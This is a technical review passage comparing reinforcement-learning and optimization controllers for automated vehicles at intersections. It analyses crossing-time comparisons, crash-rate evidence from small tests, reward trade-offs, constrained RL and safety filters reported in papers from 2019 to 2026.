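Optimizers, like learned policies, can do some of their computation in advance. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025) proposes preparing a separate solver for every possible number of cars, so that on the road each solver needs only the current positions, speeds and light timings.

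Once a method can finish within one control step, making it faster brings little benefit. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model road with four automated cars and one human-driven car. The coordination software took 0.2 ms on average, while detecting objects in the camera images took 31.6 ms, so a coordinator ten times faster would have made no noticeable difference.

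### Why VICS took longer to cross

The two controllers in the 2020 test had different objectives. The network's reward counts only time, cars that get through and collisions, whereas VICS also penalizes every acceleration and any departure from 8 m/s. The test scored both on time, which the network had been trained to reduce.

The difference in speed explains only a small part of the result. Cars controlled by the network may travel at up to 10 m/s, so they cover at most 53 m in 5.3 seconds. At 8 m/s, the same distance takes less than 7 seconds. If the cars started from similar positions under both methods, those under VICS spent more than 17 of the 24 seconds waiting, braking and setting off again. That fits the episode in which VICS stops the cars and the high risk that its cost function assigns to cars that are still well apart.

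Guan's group used the settings from the original VICS paper, so they can't easily be accused of picking bad ones. But Kamal and colleagues had chosen those settings for smooth traffic flow, not for clearing eight cars in the shortest time. A lower weight on risk might have let the cars pass closer together and brought the ratio well below 4.5.

A rough estimate also suggests that VICS was not at its best. With two cars on each road, a traffic light that gave each of the four roads six seconds of green in turn would let all eight cars go in about 24 seconds. VICS did no better than that, although it clearly outperformed traffic lights in Kamal's own tests. Researchers at Jilin University repeated this kind of comparison in 2025 and found a similar ratio in computing time but a smaller gain in crossing time.

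VICS may also have given passengers a smoother ride, which the test does not measure. When Luo's group trained their network without a reward for comfort, its accelerations fluctuated so much before the cars reached the middle of the intersection that the researchers had to smooth the trajectories afterwards.

### What a fair comparison would need

Both controllers would have to pursue the same goal. One way is to run VICS with a range of weights and plot its crossing time against how harshly it brakes and accelerates. If the network crossed faster than VICS at every level of harshness, its advantage could not be due to the weights. VICS would also need a modern solver, and the comparison should include at least one of the fast optimizers. A lower bound would help show how much room for improvement is left. *A Convex Optimal Control Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Intersection Crossing*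 (2022) calculates both a workable solution and a bound on the best possible one.

The 2020 test includes neither a traffic light nor a first-come-first-served rule like Dresner and Stone's. Both need hardly any computing, so the network could improve on them only in crossing time. Luo's group compared their coordinator with a traffic light at an intersection with three lanes per road. The coordinator was clearly better at 90 to 270 cars per lane per hour. At 360 and above, the version that handles one car per lane at a time did poorly, and even versions that handle larger groups were not necessarily better than the light.

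Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic*, offer a formula that helps to explain this. Cars on crossing paths need a longer gap between them than cars that follow one another. If cars pass a crossing point in groups of $N$ from each direction, the number that can pass per second is

$$q = \frac{1}{\tau_f + \frac{1}{N}(\tau_c - \tau_f) + \frac{l}{v}}$$

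where $\tau_f$ is the gap in time between cars that follow one another, $\tau_c$ is the gap between cars on crossing paths, $l$ is the length of a car and $v$ its speed. Suppose that the gaps are 1 and 2 seconds and that a car takes half a second to travel its own length. If single cars take turns, 1,440 can pass per hour, and in groups of four about 2,060 can. A traffic light forms such groups automatically. The price is that the first cars in a group have to wait for the others, which matters most when traffic is light. An episode with only eight cars cannot reveal any of this, so a fair test needs a steady stream of traffic at several densities. Pu's group tested their own method against both traffic lights and other coordination methods, on several layouts.

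Finally, ten episodes are too few. Guan and colleagues give the variance of the computing times but no measure of spread for the crossing times. The gap between 53 and 241 steps is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is less certain. If VICS's crossing times had a standard deviation of 60 steps, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 3.8 and 5.2. Le and Malikopoulos give a standard deviation with every travel time, and Bai and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each scenario to measure collision rates and crossing times. Both controllers should also face the same starting positions, so that neither gets easier episodes.

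## Whether it avoids collisions: claims and tests from 2019 to 2026

A usable controller should crash very rarely, so ten episodes show even less about crashes than about crossing times. Neither the 2019 preprint nor the journal version, *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, reports a collision rate. The preprint has "Conflict-free" in its title and "ensuring no collision" in its abstract, but Guan and colleagues dropped both phrases from the journal version. There they write that the policy worked well in their experiments but "cannot guarantee the safety in real-testing", and that they cannot prove it free of collisions.

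The later wording is more accurate because the method discourages collisions with a penalty, and how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

### What ten episodes can show

If the network crashes in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of ten episodes without a crash is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 26%. Ten crash-free episodes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 26%.

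| Episodes without a crash | Crash rates ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 15 | above 18% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

The test may not establish the first line of this table. In the comparison with VICS, Guan and colleagues define an episode as lasting from the start until all cars have passed. A run that ends in a crash doesn't fit that definition, so the average may exclude it. They don't say whether any cars crashed in the test.

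The training curves are another possible source of evidence. With the paper's rewards, the 53 steps measured in the comparison should give a return of about $130 - 53 = 77$, yet both training curves level off at about 50. Guan and colleagues take this plateau to mean that all eight cars pass successfully. That would fit a crossing of 80 steps, but not one of 53. There are several possible explanations:

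- Some training episodes still ended in a crash. If a clean episode returned 77 and an early crash −70, a crash rate of about 18% would bring the average down to 50.
- The program draws accelerations at random during training, which may make the crossings slower than in the later test.
- The figure of 53 may be the average time per car. The last car could then leave after about 80 steps, and a return of 50 would involve no crashes at all.
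- The program may pay the 10 points for a passing car only once per step, even when two cars pass together.

The published numbers fit any of these, or a mixture. A collision rate next to the return would have settled the matter.

### What a crash costs the policy

The reward table also sets a trade-off between safety and speed. If two cars crash at step 20, before any car has passed, the return is $-50 - 20 = -70$, about 150 points less than the 77 for a clean crossing. Saving one step of 0.1 s earns one point. Crossing one step sooner therefore raises the expected return as long as it adds less than 1/150, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the risk of a crash.

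Compare two policies. The first always gets the cars through in 63 steps and never crashes, so its return is 67. The second needs only 53 steps but crashes early in 5% of episodes, so its average return is

$$0.95 \times 77 + 0.05 \times (-70) \approx 70$$

By this measure the second policy is better, although it crashes once in every twenty episodes to save one second. PPO also discounts future rewards during training, which favours speed a little more. Discounting reduces the value of the bonuses lost in a crash, and a faster crossing earns those bonuses sooner, so they are discounted less.

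A larger crash penalty would discourage collisions, but too large a penalty could keep the cars from learning to drive. With a penalty of 500 instead of 50, an early crash would lose about 600 points, and saving a step would justify less than 0.2% of extra crash risk. But an untrained policy crashes almost every time, so under such a penalty it would score better by never moving, which loses only 100 points after discounting.

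### Constraints instead of penalties

Constrained RL avoids this balancing by keeping risk out of the reward. Li's lab tried it on a smaller intersection in March 2020, between the preprint and the journal version. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), Wen, Duan and colleagues, including Li as corresponding author, write that training which considers only reward and not potential risk "is not acceptable".

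Their central policy controls three cars in the same way as the 2020 network controls eight, and it too earns 10 points for each car that passes and loses 1 per step. A crash, however, adds 50 to a separate count, the risk. The algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{J}(\pi) \le d$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\tilde{J}$ the expected risk and $d$ the limit, here 5. A third network, alongside the actor and the critic, learns to estimate the risk. At each update, the algorithm picks the change that raises the return most among those that keep the estimated risk within the limit and the policy close to its previous version. Several learners explore in parallel, and only those whose samples allow such a change contribute to it. If none of them does, the algorithm takes a step that only lowers the risk.

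The new algorithm held the risk at around 5 and reached a return of 0, which Wen and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. For comparison, they ran PPO, the algorithm behind the 2020 paper, which ended with a risk of 30 and a return of −15. PPO's poor result may not apply to the 2020 paper, because Wen and colleagues don't make clear whether PPO's reward included a penalty for crashes. The reward they describe has none. Without one, a crash would lower PPO's return mainly through lost bonuses, whereas Guan's group did penalize crashes.

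The limit of 5 also permits many crashes. If each episode ends at the first crash and discounting is ignored, an average risk of 5 means that 10% of episodes end in a crash, and a risk of 30 means 60%. Wen and colleagues describe their algorithm as "approximately safe". Unlike a penalty, the limit prevents the policy from exceeding the permitted risk to gain speed. A designer can lower the limit to reduce crashes, but the algorithm controls an estimated average and cannot rule out a crash in any particular episode.

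In the journal version, Guan and colleagues promised to add safety constraints to the eight-car problem and named two ways of training a large network under those constraints. A penalty function method penalizes violations, usually more heavily as training goes on. A gradient projection method removes the part of each update that would break the constraints.

Constraints did appear in the group's next system, which Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Integrated Decision and Control*, but that system drives a single car and treats other road users as obstacles. It works in three stages:

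1. A planner draws several candidate paths, taking account only of fixed conditions such as the road layout and traffic lights.
2. For each path, the designers pose a constrained problem: follow the path as closely as possible without hitting anyone. Training solves these problems in advance and stores the result in two networks, one for the expected cost and one for the action.
3. On the road, the car compares the expected costs and follows the cheapest path.

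Guan and colleagues report better safety and traffic efficiency than their baselines. *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*, a follow-up, reports that the system produces a path and an action within 10 ms, but it also describes the two networks as approximations of the optimal cost and action. A constraint that holds exactly in the mathematical problem may therefore fail when the network controls the car. The system also does not solve the original task of coordinating eight cars from one place.

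### Two later tests by other groups

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, cite the 2020 paper and use PPO as a baseline. They control eight automated cars among simulated human drivers at an intersection with two lanes per approach. Their method modifies QMIX, in which each car learns to rate its possible accelerations and a second network combines the ratings into a score for the whole team. After training, the cars had 4 collisions per 20-second episode with PPO and none with QMIX. They count a collision whenever the gap between two cars falls below 0.2 m.

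This result is weak evidence about the policy from 2020. Guo and colleagues trained both methods for 1.5 million steps, while PPO needed about 33 million to level off in the experiments by Guan's group. Guo's reward also penalizes crashes only lightly. Eight cars at full speed earn up to 8 points at every step, and a collision deducts 5 points for each car involved. A crash therefore changes the total reward about as much as a fraction of a second of driving does, compared with 15 seconds in the 2020 paper. QMIX itself had 4 collisions after Guo and colleagues doubled the traffic and retrained it.

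The closest test is by Gao, Hao and colleagues at Jilin University. In *Behavior-constrained proximal policy optimization for autonomous intersection management* (2025), they point out that Guan's group did not verify the safety of its algorithm. Gao's group trained a central network with the same kinds of inputs and outputs as Guan's and ran it in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Unlike the 2020 reward, theirs penalizes near misses. At every step, the program calculates when each car in a pair on conflicting paths would reach the point where the paths meet. If the two arrival times are too close, the policy receives a penalty that grows exponentially as the gap shrinks.

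At the start of training, nearly every episode ended in a crash. The crash rate fell quickly after about 100 updates and eventually settled at about 0.425%, averaged over three training runs. That is one crash for every 235 groups of cars, or about six a day at an intersection that handled one group a minute.

At a crash rate of 0.425%, a test of ten episodes would contain no crashes about 96% of the time, since $0.99575^{10} \approx 0.96$. Under the 2020 reward table, such a rate lowers the average return by about 0.6 points, which is less than the penalty for a single step's delay. Eliminating the last few crashes therefore adds very little to the return that PPO maximizes, and a researcher who looks only at the training curve cannot see them.

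Gao and colleagues prevented these crashes by adding a braking rule outside the network. If two cars are about to reach the same point at nearly the same time, the one without right of way under Chinese traffic law brakes at 5 m/s² until the other has cleared the point. The network then resumes control. With this rule, the simulations had no collisions, but traffic efficiency fell by 8.06% and comfort by 6.4%.

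They also tested VICS in two ways. When the simulator paused for each calculation, as it must have done in the 2020 comparison, VICS had no collisions. It crashed less often than a trained network without the braking rule, which suggests that the long waits under VICS come partly from avoiding collisions. When the cars kept moving while the solver worked, 63.5% of the runs ended in a crash, because the solver took 1.63 seconds on average to produce a new command. This result supports the practical argument for a fast network.

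Gao and colleagues report that their method was 43.7% more efficient than VICS with the simulator paused and 67.0% more efficient than VICS running live. These percentages could refer to a shorter crossing time or more cars per hour, so they cannot be compared directly with the factor of 4.5 from 2020.

### Better rewards and safety filters in 2026

Researchers have since developed two approaches further. One adds more information about danger to the reward, and the other checks the network's actions before the cars carry them out.

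Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, took the first approach at a simulated four-way intersection. They based the reward on a *control barrier function*, a measure of safety such as the distance between two cars, together with a limit on how fast that measure may shrink. The policy gets a lower reward whenever its action breaks the limit. They scored each policy by adding a point for every car that reached its exit, subtracting one for every collision and deducting a little for rough driving. Averaged over all the settings they tried, policies trained with this reward scored 7.2, compared with −2.8 for a reward based on distance and −2.3 for one based on the time left before a collision. With the best settings, the new reward scored 8.5 and the time-based one 7.7, so the main benefit of the new reward was that it needed less tuning. The number of collisions cannot be worked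 out from the score.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a centrally trained controller on real roads. The controller runs on a roadside computer and is penalized for short times to collision as well as for crashes. In simulations of three Japanese intersections, each with 2,000 passages by automated cars, it had fewer conflicts, meaning dangerous encounters that need not end in a crash, than two conventional driving systems. In trials on a university campus, it reached a decision in about 42 ms and kept a stopping distance of 8.5 m from pedestrians. These results do not give a collision rate either.

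In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) counted collisions for policies trained on either a roundabout or an intersection without traffic lights, both copied from real sites in Germany. On the map used in training, policies with their safety-based reward collided 0.05 times per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for a reward based on time to collision. On the other map, the rate for the policies with the safety-based reward rose to 0.59. These figures include contact with the edge of the lane. A policy that is fairly safe on its training map can therefore be unsafe elsewhere, which is a concern for a network that has driven at only one intersection.

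The same study then adds a safety filter. Gao's braking rule works only if it takes effect early enough, since a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. Xu and colleagues check for this directly. At every step, the filter calculates what would happen if all the cars braked to a standstill along their routes, and records the smallest safety margin $B$ along the way. It accepts an action only if

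$$B_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - \lambda)\,B_{\text{now}}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With a margin of 2 m and $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, the next step must leave a margin of at least 1 m. If the policy's action fails the check, the filter looks for a similar one that passes. If it finds none, the car brakes.

Braking always passes, because the filter confirmed at the previous step that the cars can stop safely. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that the filter always has a safe action available. Older filters check only one step ahead, so they can let the cars reach a state where no permitted amount of braking is enough.

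To test the filter, they took ten policies from early in training, when cars still crashed often. In 60 one-minute simulations with 12 or 16 cars at a time, cars driven by these policies collided 1.39 times per kilometre. With the filter they did not collide at all, while five filters that look one step ahead still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre. The new filter also raised the number of cars reaching their exits from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, because a car that crashed had to start again on a new route. It took 12.6 ms per step.

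Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the roundabout with cars controlled by filtered policies. None of these cars collided over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

The proof assumes that every vehicle is automated and cooperative, shares its position and route without delay, and moves exactly as the model predicts. It also assumes that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Real traffic may not satisfy these assumptions. The guarantee also covers only the instants at which the controller acts, every 0.1 s. A car at the speed limit of 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between these instants, while the filter requires a clearance of only 10 cm between vehicles.

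The filter needs only the proposed action, so it can work with any planner, including in principle the eight-car network from 2020. That network was trained to get cars across as quickly as possible, with no penalty for near misses, so the filter would probably intervene often and make crossings somewhat slower.
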